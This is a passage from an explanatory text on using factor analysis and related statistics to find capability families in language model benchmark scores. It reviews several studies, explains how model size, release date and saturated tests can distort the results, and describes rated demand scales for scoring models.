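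In practice, PCA keeps the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation table, while factor analysis replaces them. Principal axis factoring, a common form of factor analysis, replaces each 1 with an estimate of the proportion of that test's variance shared with the other tests. It then extracts factors, uses them to improve the estimates, and repeats until the estimates barely change. In the example, the shared proportion is 0.8 for every test. The first two eigenvalues fall from 2.4 and 1.2 to 2.2 and 1.0, and the other two fall to zero. The general factor accounts for 55% of the total variance and the contrast for 25%, and the remaining 20% is specific to individual tests.

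PCA is reasonable for condensing a table of scores or predicting scores on another benchmark. Factor analysis is better for claims about the abilities behind the scores, because it separates variation shared across tests from variation specific to one test, such as that caused by mistakes in its answer key. The two methods usually give similar results when the tests correlate strongly, though the share of variance explained will be somewhat higher under PCA.

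### Rotating and naming

A factor that contrasts reasoning with social ability is hard to describe as a family. Researchers therefore usually rotate the factors they have kept, replacing them with combinations of them that are easier to interpret. Rotation changes the loadings but not how well the factors fit the correlations.

In the example, one new component is the sum of the two old ones and the other is their difference, each rescaled. The reasoning tests now load 0.94 on the first and 0.16 on the second, and the social tests do the reverse. Each component explains 45% of the variance. The general component that explained 60% no longer appears in the results, although the models have not changed.

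That rotation keeps the two components uncorrelated. An oblique rotation lets factors correlate, which seems more natural for abilities. In the example, each test then loads 0.89 on its own factor and zero on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.375. Multiplying these values gives back the original correlations: 0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 0.8 for two tests in the same family, and 0.89 × 0.375 × 0.89 ≈ 0.3 for two tests in different families.

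A third description also fits the table perfectly. In it, every test loads 0.55 on a general factor and 0.71 on a factor for its own pair, with all the factors uncorrelated. The general factor now accounts for only 30% of the variance. A researcher could therefore truthfully report a general factor with 60, 55 or 30% of the variance, or two families and no general factor, from the same sixteen numbers. It would be a mistake to treat "models have one general factor" and "models have separate reasoning and social abilities" as rival findings without checking how each researcher arrived at them.

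Finally, someone has to name the factors, normally by looking for what the tests with the highest loadings have in common. The calculation doesn't identify this shared feature. If the two social tests in the example were also the only ones with very long prompts, "handling long prompts" would be as good a name as "social ability".

### Three factors in 29 early models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is the first well-known study of this kind on language models. Ryan Burnell later led the work on DeepMind's list of faculties, but here he and his colleagues started without a list and looked for structure in the scores. They took results for 29 models from HELM, a public collection of tests from Stanford University. They kept 27 of its 34 tasks, dropping some that had too many missing scores and others with no clear link to a cognitive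 ability. The models date from 2020 to early 2023 and include several versions of GPT-3.

The correlations were mostly positive, averaging 0.56. The scree plot suggested three or four factors and the Hull method three. After an oblique rotation, the three factors explained 82% of the variance. Comprehension, the largest, accounted for 33% and was defined by tasks such as summarising BBC articles (loading 0.91) and answering questions about a story (0.86). The reasoning factor included school arithmetic problems (0.96) and puzzles about abstract patterns. The third factor, core language modelling, covered the plain prediction of text, such as guessing the next words of a tweet.

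To help name the factors, Burnell had labelled each task beforehand with the main ability he thought it required. The labels matched the factors fairly well, with some odd exceptions. A test of social bias and a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods have two of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor, and a task of spotting toxic comments loads 0.83. Two tests of deductive reasoning load only 0.40 and 0.28.

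The bias and falsehood tests may fall under the reasoning factor simply because two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003, did unusually well on them. Burnell and colleagues suggest instead that these tests require a model to work out the answer on the spot when its stored associations would mislead it, and they may be right. But the two models score 3.11 and 3.58 on the factor, where the standard deviation is about 1. The next best model scores 1.04, and 23 of the 29 are below zero. Based on the sum of squared scores, the two models supply about 78% of the factor's variance. Any tests on which both did unusually well would correlate with each other, whatever the tests measured. Someone who repeated the analysis without these models might not find the factor.

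The language-modelling factor probably has a simpler origin, which is that developers had trained some of the 29 models to follow instructions and left others as plain text predictors. Models with this extra training tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50), which makes sense because the training rewards useful answers over likely ones. Including both kinds of model in the table can therefore separate the two abilities, and the separation might have been much weaker if all the models had received the same training.

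Burnell and colleagues discuss the small sample. By conventional measures, the three-factor model fits badly. Its comparative fit index, which measures how much better it fits than a model that assumes no correlations, is 0.70, and psychologists usually want at least 0.90. The researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples and estimates the number of factors as part of the calculation. It also found three factors, with much the same tests in each, which makes it less likely that they are a quirk of one statistical method. Both analyses included the two outlying models, so this check doesn't address their influence on the result.

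### General factors in larger samples

A year later, there were enough public results for a much larger study. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) began with 3,862 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Many were near-copies of each other, since anyone can take a model, adjust it slightly and upload the result. Counting these separately would make the sample look larger than it was. Ilić and Gignac used a clustering method to remove near-duplicates, then removed models with very similar names and the same size, which left 591. Two looser selections, with 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

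Burnell and colleagues used an exploratory analysis, in which every test may load on every factor. Ilić and Gignac used a confirmatory analysis, in which the researcher decides in advance which tests belong to which factor, sets the other loadings to zero, and checks whether the model fits the data. They chose 12 tests to represent four of the broad abilities in CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge.

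The four CHC abilities did not fit the data, as the earlier failure to sort these models by CHC ability showed. Kearns reports that the statistical model that did fit had a comparative fit index of 0.984. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests in people, according to Ilić and Gignac. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor combined reading with specialist knowledge. Ilić and Gignac called their general factor "artificial general ability" to leave open whether it reflects intelligence or just how much a model has learned.

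By March 2026, Haznitrama and colleagues could use newer models and harder tests. Their main project was NeuroCognition, a set of adapted neuropsychological tests, but they first ran a factor analysis on existing results for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The results came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. The benchmarks include tests of difficult science questions, competition mathematics, programming, long documents, following instructions, and work as an agent.

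Haznitrama and colleagues used principal axis factoring, and parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The loadings range from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, which is 59% for Humanity's Last Exam and 89% for GPQA Diamond. They conclude that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, which was one of their reasons for building new tests.

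Even τ-bench, the closest of the ten benchmarks to a test of social ability, loads 0.82 on the same factor as the mathematics and coding tests. In τ-bench, a model deals with a simulated customer and has to use tools to resolve the customer's problem.

### Why the studies found different numbers of families

| | Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | Haznitrama and colleagues, 2026 |
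|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 29 | 591 | 156 |
| Tests | 27 | 12 | 10 |
| Average correlation | 0.56 | 0.73 | about 0.75 (implied by the loadings) |
| How they fixed the number of factors | Hull method | Fit of models specified in advance | Parallel analysis |
| Result | Three correlated factors, 82% together | General factor with 66%, and one smaller factor | One factor with 75% |

The way the studies count factors explains some of the apparent increase in models' uniformity between 2023 and 2026. If k tests have an average correlation of r, the first principal component must account for at least (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. For Burnell and colleagues' 27 tests, this minimum is about 58%. Their data therefore contain a large general component, which the rotation divided among three correlated factors.

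The same formula gives at least 75% for Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests. Their published figure is lower, at 66%, because their smaller factor accounts for some of the variance that the reading and knowledge tests share. Haznitrama and colleagues had no second factor. The average correlations are nearly the same in the two studies, so the difference between 66% and 75% isn't evidence that the general factor has grown stronger.

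The choice of tests probably explains much of why Burnell and colleagues found a lower average correlation, 0.56. Four of their 27 tasks measured the prediction of text or sensitivity to grammar, and these correlated weakly with the reasoning tasks. The bias test, for example, correlated at 0.19 with one of the prediction tasks and 0.04 with the grammar task. Neither of the later studies was designed to measure text prediction, so neither could find a family for it. Developers compete on all ten of the well-known benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues used, so a developer who improves a model for one has good reason to improve it for the others.

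The correlations also depend on which models are tested. Besides the two outliers and the mixture of training methods in the 2023 sample, a wide range of model sizes and release dates can raise the correlations between almost any tests, and may produce much of the general factor.

The rules for choosing the number of factors also differed, but it is hard to tell how much that contributed. In the 2026 data, the general component explains so much of the variance that the other nine components' eigenvalues add up to only about 2.3. Even the generous Kaiser criterion, which keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, could have added at most two factors. In the 2023 data, different methods all gave three or four factors. The choice of rule matters more in borderline cases, such as a PCA by Ruan and colleagues that Kearns describes. It covered 77 models and seven benchmarks, and the first component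 explained about 80% of the variance. Ruan and colleagues kept three components because that number best predicted other tasks. The second and third had eigenvalues totaling about 1.2, so the Kaiser criterion would have kept at most one of them.

Despite their differences, two of the studies found reading and knowledge in a single factor, whereas CHC theory separates them. The 2023 comprehension factor includes tests of factual knowledge as well as reading, and recalling facts from Wikipedia loads 0.82 on it. Ilić and Gignac, using different models and mostly different tests, also found reading and specialist knowledge in one factor. A plausible reason is that people learn to read at school and pick up knowledge of law or chemistry later and to different degrees, while a language model acquires both from the same text. The evidence is limited to two studies of models from 2024 or earlier,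 but this factor is a better candidate for a family specific to models than anything found in only one sample.

Labelling tests by theory is less reliable. Burnell labelled HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, as domain knowledge, while Ilić and Gignac classed it as fluid reasoning. In the 2023 factor analysis, it loaded on the comprehension factor at 0.88. A comparison that used HellaSwag to represent reasoning could rank models quite differently from one that used arithmetic problems.

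### Families that the table cannot show

A factor analysis can only group the tests it contains. Suppose the researcher in the invented example had no negotiation test. The three remaining correlations stay the same, but the eigenvalues become 1.98, 0.82 and 0.2. Only the first exceeds 1, so the Kaiser criterion now keeps one component, which explains 66% of the variance. Theory of mind loads 0.56 on it, and the two reasoning tests each load 0.91. The researcher would probably conclude that theory of mind and reasoning belong to one general ability, even though theory of mind clearly went with negotiation in the full table.

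Without either social test, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, and the "general" component accounts for 90% of the variance. Removing the two social tests one at a time therefore raises its share from 60% to 66% to 90%, although the models are the same. A high percentage may only mean that the tests are alike. One test per ability is also not enough, because factor analysis treats variance that a test shares with no other test as error. Haznitrama and colleagues had only one test like τ-bench among their ten, so they could hardly have found a social family even if models have one.

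Physical ability is the extreme case, because none of the three studies included a test of handling objects or moving through a room. No physical factor could have appeared, whichever rule or rotation the researchers chose. It also can't be inferred from the existing scores. The correlation between a mathematics test and a coding test is calculated from those two sets of scores alone, so it would be the same whether skill with objects tracked mathematics perfectly or was unrelated to it. The finding that one factor explains 75% of the variance on ten text benchmarks therefore doesn't show whether the models that lead on those benchmarks would also be the best at controlling a robot.

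Adding the missing column is hard because most language models have never controlled a robot, so their cells would be empty. The correlation could be calculated only from systems that took both kinds of test, and these may be too few or unusual. Memory presents a milder version of the same problem. Ilić and Gignac would have liked to cover more of CHC theory, but in 2024 there was no memory-span test that evaluators used consistently on language models. They also left out visual tests because they regarded the models as limited to text.

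Burnell and colleagues note that HELM's designers meant its tasks to cover many abilities, but the tasks may measure only three, and finding others may take new kinds of test. They also propose saving money by replacing large collections of tests with a few tasks for each factor. This is sensible for models like the ones in the table. But if a new training method later separates two abilities whose scores used to rise and fall together, a shortened collection would miss the change, because the tests that could have shown it would have been dropped as redundant.

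Haznitrama and colleagues filled some of the gaps in 2026 by giving ten models tests of memory for locations, mental flexibility and visual reasoning. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, which is mostly consistent with a general factor. However, the picture version of the visual reasoning test, which asks for the missing piece of a pattern, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. This was partly because Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat GPT-5 on every type of picture. The picture version did correlate at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another benchmark of abstract visual puzzles.

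This is the pattern to expect if visual reasoning is a family of its own, but it comes from very few models. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The correlation with ARC-AGI-2 comes from six models, and the true value could be as low as 0.2. Haznitrama and colleagues reported only correlations for the new tests, and ten models would have been far too few for a factor analysis. To find out whether visual reasoning is separate from the general factor, someone would have to run several such tests on most of the 156 models that already have scores on the other benchmarks, leaving out those that can't take images.

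## Checking that a family is more than model size or release date

Scores on two tests can correlate just because some models are large and new while others are small and old. Tests that correlate only for this reason make a poor capability family, because a model that does unusually well for its size on one is no more likely to do well on the others.

Suppose a researcher gives two tests to ten small models from 2023 and ten large models from 2025. The large models average 30 points higher on each test. Within each group, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 points, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. The correlation over all 20 models is still 0.9, because nearly all the variation is between the groups.

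The same thing can happen with people. In a primary school, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Psychologists avoid this by comparing people with others their own age, as the Wechsler norms do. Nobody has comparable norms for models, which also differ far more in size than children do. The models Kearns analysed range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

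### Shared ancestry and shared targets

Near-copies of a model make a sample look larger than it is and can create correlations. If the original happens to be good at both programming and history, including 30 adjusted copies will raise the correlation between scores in the two subjects, even though only one training run produced that combination.

Shared training text can have a similar effect, and so can training towards known benchmarks, as Krakauer points out. Preparing a model for well-known tests of mathematics and programming raises its scores on both. If some developers do this and others don't, the correlation between the tests partly reflects differences in how much they prepared their models.

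Release dates are public and developers often publish model sizes, so researchers can control for both statistically. Few developers publish enough about their training data for researchers to do the same with it, so they have to reduce its influence by choosing models and tests carefully.

### Holding size fixed

A partial correlation estimates how closely two tests would correlate among models of the same size. One way to calculate it is to predict each test score from size, subtract the prediction from the actual score, and correlate the two sets of differences. Researchers normally use the logarithm of size, because multiplying a model's size by ten tends to affect scores more consistently than adding a fixed number of parameters.

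The three ordinary correlations are enough to calculate it directly. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with log size, the partial correlation is

(r₁₂ − r₁ₛr₂ₛ) / √((1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²))

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 across 30 models, and each correlates at 0.85 with log model size. Size alone would make the tests correlate at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. The partial correlation controlling for log size is (0.8 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225), or about 0.28. With only 30 models, a partial correlation that large could easily arise by chance even if the tests were related only through size.

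Holding model size fixed can also reveal a family. Suppose a third test correlates at 0.7 with the first and at 0.85 with log size. In the original table, that 0.7 looks much like the 0.8 between the first two tests, so a researcher might put all three in one family. With size held fixed, the third test's correlation with the first drops to −0.08, while the first two tests remain weakly related.

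The result depends heavily on how well size predicts the scores. If the first two tests each correlated with log size at 0.7 instead of 0.85, their partial correlation would be 0.61. The result also depends on how the researcher measures size. A common estimate of the computation used in training is 6 × parameters × tokens of training text. For the smallest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, that is 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²² operations. Training a model with the same number of parameters on ten times as much text would take ten times the computation, but the two models would count as equally large by parameters. Holding the parameter count fixed therefore doesn't remove the effect of the extra training, which can still make tests correlate.

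Larger models are more capable, so a measure of how capable a model is should not subtract the effect of size. The partial correlation measures only whether models that are good for their size at one test are also good for their size at another. This is closer to what it means for two capabilities to belong to the same family.

### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns tried this on a large scale, using 4,395 open models from a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac had used. The scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles chosen because earlier language models did worse on them than the average human rater. The tasks are all multiple-choice and include counting objects, spotting sarcasm and working out who has which object after a series of swaps.

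When Kearns removed the part of each score that log parameter count could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% to 49% of the total variance. These drops are modest because size predicted the scores only moderately well, explaining 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the task. Much of the positive correlation between tasks therefore remains among models with the same number of parameters.

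The structured capabilities model includes size in the factor analysis itself. Kearns keeps the standard factor model, x = Lf + e, and adds an equation for the factor values f. If model j has nⱼ parameters, its value on capability k is

fₖⱼ = wₖ log nⱼ + εₖⱼ

where wₖ is the effect of size on that capability, and εₖⱼ is how far the model is above or below what its size predicts. Size therefore affects the capabilities, and the capabilities affect the scores.

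The other change is to the scores. Accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line, since it starts near the level of guessing and stops at 100%. Kearns therefore replaces each score b with log((b − c) / (1 − b)), where c is the score from guessing, and then shifts and rescales the result for each task. On a four-option test, a score of 62.5%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, becomes 0 before rescaling. A gain of five percentage points from there adds 0.27, while the same gain from 90% adds 0.77, which makes sense if the last few questions are the hardest.

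An ordinary five-factor analysis of the raw scores gave one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and a second, which explained 16%. In the full structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by model size, and that Ilić and Gignac's general factor probably was too.

This conclusion does not follow from the results. Kearns also ran the analysis with the transformed scores but without size, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation had therefore split up the dominant factor before size entered the model. Size also explained less than half (47%) of the variation in the original dominant factor. The new factors may still contain a strong general component, because the method lets factors correlate. The analysis does show that a figure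 like 72% depends on a fairly technical choice about how to express the scores.

The evidence from model fit is mixed. Kearns used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better. It falls when a statistical model makes the data more likely and rises with each extra quantity the model has to estimate. Adding size reduced the AIC from 222,038 to 218,743 on the transformed scores, with only five extra estimates. But the comparative fit index fell slightly, from 0.984 to 0.978, and the other measures of absolute fit also got worse. So size contains useful information about the capabilities, but five capabilities do not fully account for how size relates to all 19 tasks.

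The three large factors also differ in the model size at which they start to rise. The first starts to rise at smaller sizes and covers tasks such as counting objects and working out dates. The second starts at larger sizes and includes sarcasm and judgements about causes. The third appears mostly in the largest models and covers tasks that require keeping track of changes over several steps. Kearns reads these factors as interpretable capabilities, and they may be. They could also partly be levels of difficulty, because tests that models begin to pass at about the same size tend to correlate even if they require different abilities.

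### Predicting tasks that the analysis has not seen

A harder test of a factor is whether it helps to predict scores on new tasks, as it should if it reflects a real capability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) had already developed a method for making such predictions. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers normally find one by training the same kind of model at several sizes, which is expensive. An observational scaling law uses models that others have already trained.

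The method starts with a PCA of benchmark scores and treats each model's first three components as its capabilities, S. Within a model line, these depend on training computation C:

S = θ log C + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between model lines because some developers get more capability from the same amount of computation. The predicted accuracy on a new task is σ(β·S + α), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. β and α depend on the task but not on the model line, so a researcher can estimate them using models from many developers.

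Ruan and colleagues used 77 models from 21 model lines. Within each line with comparable training, the logarithm of training computation explained over 90% of the variation in the first component. So if a table contains several sizes of one model, its first component will largely measure scale. The differences that remain between lines can reflect developers' choices. For example, the researchers included lines trained specifically on code, which would help produce the programming component they found even if general-purpose models had no separate programming ability.

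The researchers fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones more accurately than they could from computation alone. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including a version of Llama with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions again did well. Predictions made in advance are good evidence because nobody can adjust the formula to fit the results. Their accuracy shows that the components are useful, but it is weaker evidence for separate families because a single general component could account for much of it.

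Kearns compared the two approaches by leaving out each of the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks in turn. Each method estimated five capabilities from the other 18 tasks. Kearns then used the bottom 80% of scores on the omitted task to estimate how those scores depended on the capabilities, and tested how well each method predicted the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
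| PCA, as in observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

Both sets of capabilities predict much better than parameter count, so they contain information that parameter count does not. The evidence that the structured model predicts better than PCA is weaker. The structured model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a fair coin would give at least 12 heads in 19 tosses about 18% of the time. Kearns reports that the difference in average error is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One task, which asks when a person could have gone somewhere, accounts for about 70% of that difference. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for PCA.

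The structured model also differs from PCA in three ways: it includes size, allows for errors and uses transformed scores to estimate the capabilities. Even if it clearly outperformed PCA, we would not know which of these differences helped. Kearns also did not remove related models, and the 4,395 models have only 64 distinct architectures.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, deal with ancestry more directly. They object that Ruan's method fits and predicts poorly because it needs too many separate coefficients for different model lines. They split each skill into a part shared by a whole model line and a part that depends on the model's parameter count and amount of training text. Parameters and text have the same effects in every line, so the shared part shows whether a line is good or bad for its scale.

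They applied this to 285 models and 12 benchmarks, and settled on four skills: mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. The line-level part of logical reasoning correlated at more than 0.5 with the line-level parts of mathematics and common sense. Developers whose models were unusually good at logic for their scale tended to produce models that were also good at mathematics and common sense. This is some of the best evidence that scores on different tests share more than the effect of scale.

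The analysis has weaknesses, though. Cai and colleagues count a model and its instruction-trained version as separate lines, so many of their 170 lines are closely related. They also define each skill by a benchmark that they assume measures nothing else, so some of the separation between skills comes from that assumption. The common-sense benchmark and the logic benchmark come from different versions of the leaderboard, and only 98 models appear in both. The analysis also does not control for release date, and newer lines may be better at everything than older lines of the same scale because training methods have improved.

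### Krakauer's analysis over time

Krakauer looked at release date instead of size. His 39 models were released from 2019 to 2025, and 19 of them had complete scores on the five core tests. These tests cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programs (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

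The effective number of dimensions is one way to summarise such a result. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared variance shares, so five equal components would give 5 and a single component with all the variance would give 1. Krakauer's shares are 90%, 6.6%, 1.9%, 0.9% and 0.6%, so the sum is about 0.815 and the effective number is about 1.2. He also reports that this number rises to 1.9 as reasoning models join the sample. That cannot be right for the full set of 19, because the number can be at most 1/0.9², or about 1.23, when the first component has 90% of the variance.

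Krakauer then removed the trend over time by predicting each test score from release date and analysing what date didn't predict. Date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on each test. With the trend removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71. Steady improvement over time therefore can't explain the whole general factor. But developers often release small and large models together, so size may explain part of what remains. Kearns controlled for size but not date. Krakauer controlled only for date, and he had parameter counts for just 13 models, too few to control for both well.

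The title of his paper refers to a "rise and fall" of the general factor. He divided the models into four periods and ran a separate PCA for each, using four of the five tests:

| Period | Models | First component's share | Second eigenvalue as published | Second eigenvalue, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.8 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.2 |
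| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.4 |

Krakauer notes that in the first and last periods, the second eigenvalue exceeds 1, the threshold in the Kaiser criterion. He takes this as a hint that the tests measured two factors in those periods.

The first of these results comes from an arithmetical error. Three models can produce at most two eigenvalues above zero, so if the first component has 79% of the variance, the second has the other 21%. A second eigenvalue of 1.24 would then make the total about 6, but the eigenvalues for four standardised tests should add up to 4. The second eigenvalue should therefore be about 0.84, below the threshold. The error comes from dividing by the number of models when standardising the scores but by one less than that number when calculating the correlations, which makes the eigenvalues 50% too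 large with three models. His appendix gives lower second eigenvalues for the two middle periods, 0.24 and 0.42, which match the rescaled values.

In the last period, the rescaled second eigenvalue is about 1.41, still above the Kaiser criterion's threshold of 1. But the criterion is useless with only four models. At most three eigenvalues can then be above zero, and they sum to 4, so they average 1.33 and the second will often exceed 1 even if the tests are unrelated.

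Krakauer acknowledges much of this. In his appendix, he uses parallel analysis with 10,000 shuffled tables for each comparison. The first component passes in all seven analyses, and the second passes in none. He did not test the first period, and he says the last has too few models to test. The fall to 64% and the second factor therefore describe only four particular models.

He puts more weight on the change between the middle periods, where the first component's share of the five-test variance fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. He attributes the fall to developers specialising. Those shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. With seven models, a measured correlation of 0.90 between two tests is compatible with a true value from about 0.46 to 0.99. The average over ten pairs varies less, but all ten come from the same seven models, so the fall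 could easily be due to chance.

His evidence that abilities trade off against each other has a different problem. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, and the average was −0.24. But when all five tests load about equally on that component, as they did here, each model's standardised scores must sum to roughly zero once it is removed. A model above zero on one test must then be below zero on others, which makes the average correlation about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

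The correlations with release date held fixed are more informative. School arithmetic and programming correlated at 0.90, and competition mathematics and science at 0.86, while school arithmetic and science correlated at only 0.47. Krakauer calls the two pairs execution and reasoning. They may be real families, but the first pair is also much easier than the second, so difficulty could explain the pattern, as it could for Kearns's factors. Adding a harder programming test and an easier science test would help settle this. The harder programming test should correlate more strongly with the original one if the pairs reflect content, and with competition mathematics if they reflect difficulty.

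### How saturated tests weaken a factor

Krakauer treats a test as saturated once the best models score above about 90%, because it can no longer separate them. In his data, the best MMLU score levels off at about 94%. Saturation can make a general factor appear to weaken even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before.

Suppose four tests all measure the same ability, and each score includes random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between any two tests is 100/(100 + 9), or about 0.92, and the first component explains 94% of the variance. Now suppose the models bunch together near the top, and the standard deviation of their true scores falls to 4 points. The correlation becomes 16/(16 + 9), or 0.64, and the first component's share falls to 73%. No model has specialised, but random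 error now makes up more of the variation. This could account for part of the decline Krakauer found between periods, because models released within a few months of each other tend to have similar scores.

A ceiling can also create a false family. If two unrelated tests both saturate early, almost all the variation in their scores will come from the weakest models, which do badly on both. The tests will then correlate with each other more than with harder tests.

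### Checks to run before accepting a family

A good first step is to keep only one model from each model line and repeat the analysis. Scale explains most of the variation within a line, so a second size of the same model adds little information about which capabilities go together. Adjusted copies of a model should count as part of its line. The researcher can choose a model from each line at random, repeat the choice many times, and see whether the same tests keep grouping together. This would shrink Ruan's sample from 77 models to 21, which is too few to show anything but a very clear pattern.

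Resampling the models also helps. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original table, allowing repeats, and recalculates the factors, perhaps a thousand times. If theory of mind joins the social tests in 950 of the samples, the grouping doesn't depend on a few models. If it joins them in only 600, there isn't enough data to tell whether it belongs there. Drawing whole model lines is better than drawing single models, because otherwise copies of one model will make the results look too stable.

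A simpler version leaves out one model at a time. When Krakauer did this for his five core tests, removing DeepSeek V3 changed the direction of the first, general component the most, but only by 5.6 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean an unrelated component. The general component therefore depends little on any one model, though this doesn't show that it is independent of size.

Before either check, the researcher should drop saturated tests, or at least see whether the result holds without them. The number of questions gives a rough guide to when a test can no longer separate models. On a test with 250 questions, a score of 95% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so models scoring between 94% and 96% are practically tied. A test so hard that most models are guessing has the same problem.

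The last check is to predict scores on a test that the analysis did not use, for model lines that it did not use either. Scores from the family have to predict them better than size and release date alone, because almost any set of scores predicts better than no information. For example, to find out where theory of mind belongs, a researcher could predict theory-of-mind scores first from size, date and several reasoning tests, and then from size, date and the same number of social tests of similar difficulty. If the social tests give clearly smaller errors, that is a good reason to put theory of mind in a social family. If neither set improves on size and date, the scores don't support putting it in either family.

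## Scoring a model on a family

Once a family has passed checks like these, an evaluator can score models on it. This means choosing tests, combining their results, accounting for different models having taken different tests, and fixing the testing conditions. Some of these choices can change a score by tens of percentage points.

### Choosing the tests

Burnell and colleagues, who drew up DeepMind's list of ten faculties, also set five requirements for the tasks that measure them. A task should target a specific ability, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. It should be held out, meaning kept private, because a model trained on the answers may only be repeating them. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy for people to the limit of human ability, and they should vary in format.

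Evaluators can easily neglect the difficulty and format of questions. A set of only hard academic questions will miss simple things a model can't do. Using a single format can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the family. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the algebra problems far more often when they were presented in words than in pictures. Burnell and colleagues therefore want a mixture of multiple choice and open answers, text and images, and single questions and tasks with several steps.

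The five requirements are hard to meet at once. If only the owner can see the questions, outsiders can't spot a wrong answer key, so the independent check matters more. Varying the format makes targeting harder, because a picture of balanced scales tests vision as well as algebra. Mixing formats still helps, because each brings in a different extra ability, so no single extra ability affects every test in the family.

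Targeting is probably the hardest requirement. The week-long negotiation over the price of parts tests reading, arithmetic and memory as well as social ability. An evaluator could cut it down to one question about what the supplier wants, but that would remove most of what makes negotiating difficult.

### Rating what each question demands

Another approach is to record which abilities each question needs, since most need several. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates every question on 18 scales from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and "mind modelling", which includes theory of mind. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science and everyday life.

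In a well-known test of theory of mind, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this test could be level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for reasoning about quantities. A puzzle about what follows from statements like "all A are B" and "no C are D" could be level 4 for logic and level 0 for mind modelling.

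The remaining two scales cover what makes a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, so an evaluator who marks blocks of ten additions as a whole, right or wrong, will underrate its arithmetic. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet or in a textbook. If the rating is low, the model may have memorised the answer. Zhou and colleagues also record how often a guess would be wrong, which is 75% of the time for a question with four options.

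Rating this many questions by hand would be very expensive, so GPT-4o rated them using written descriptions of each level with three example questions. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and then reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o therefore applies the descriptions much as people do, although this doesn't show that the levels match what is difficult for a model.

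To score a model on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and it correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions used to fit that curve. Adding enough copies of the test's level 5 questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, so the model's ability would still be 4.3.

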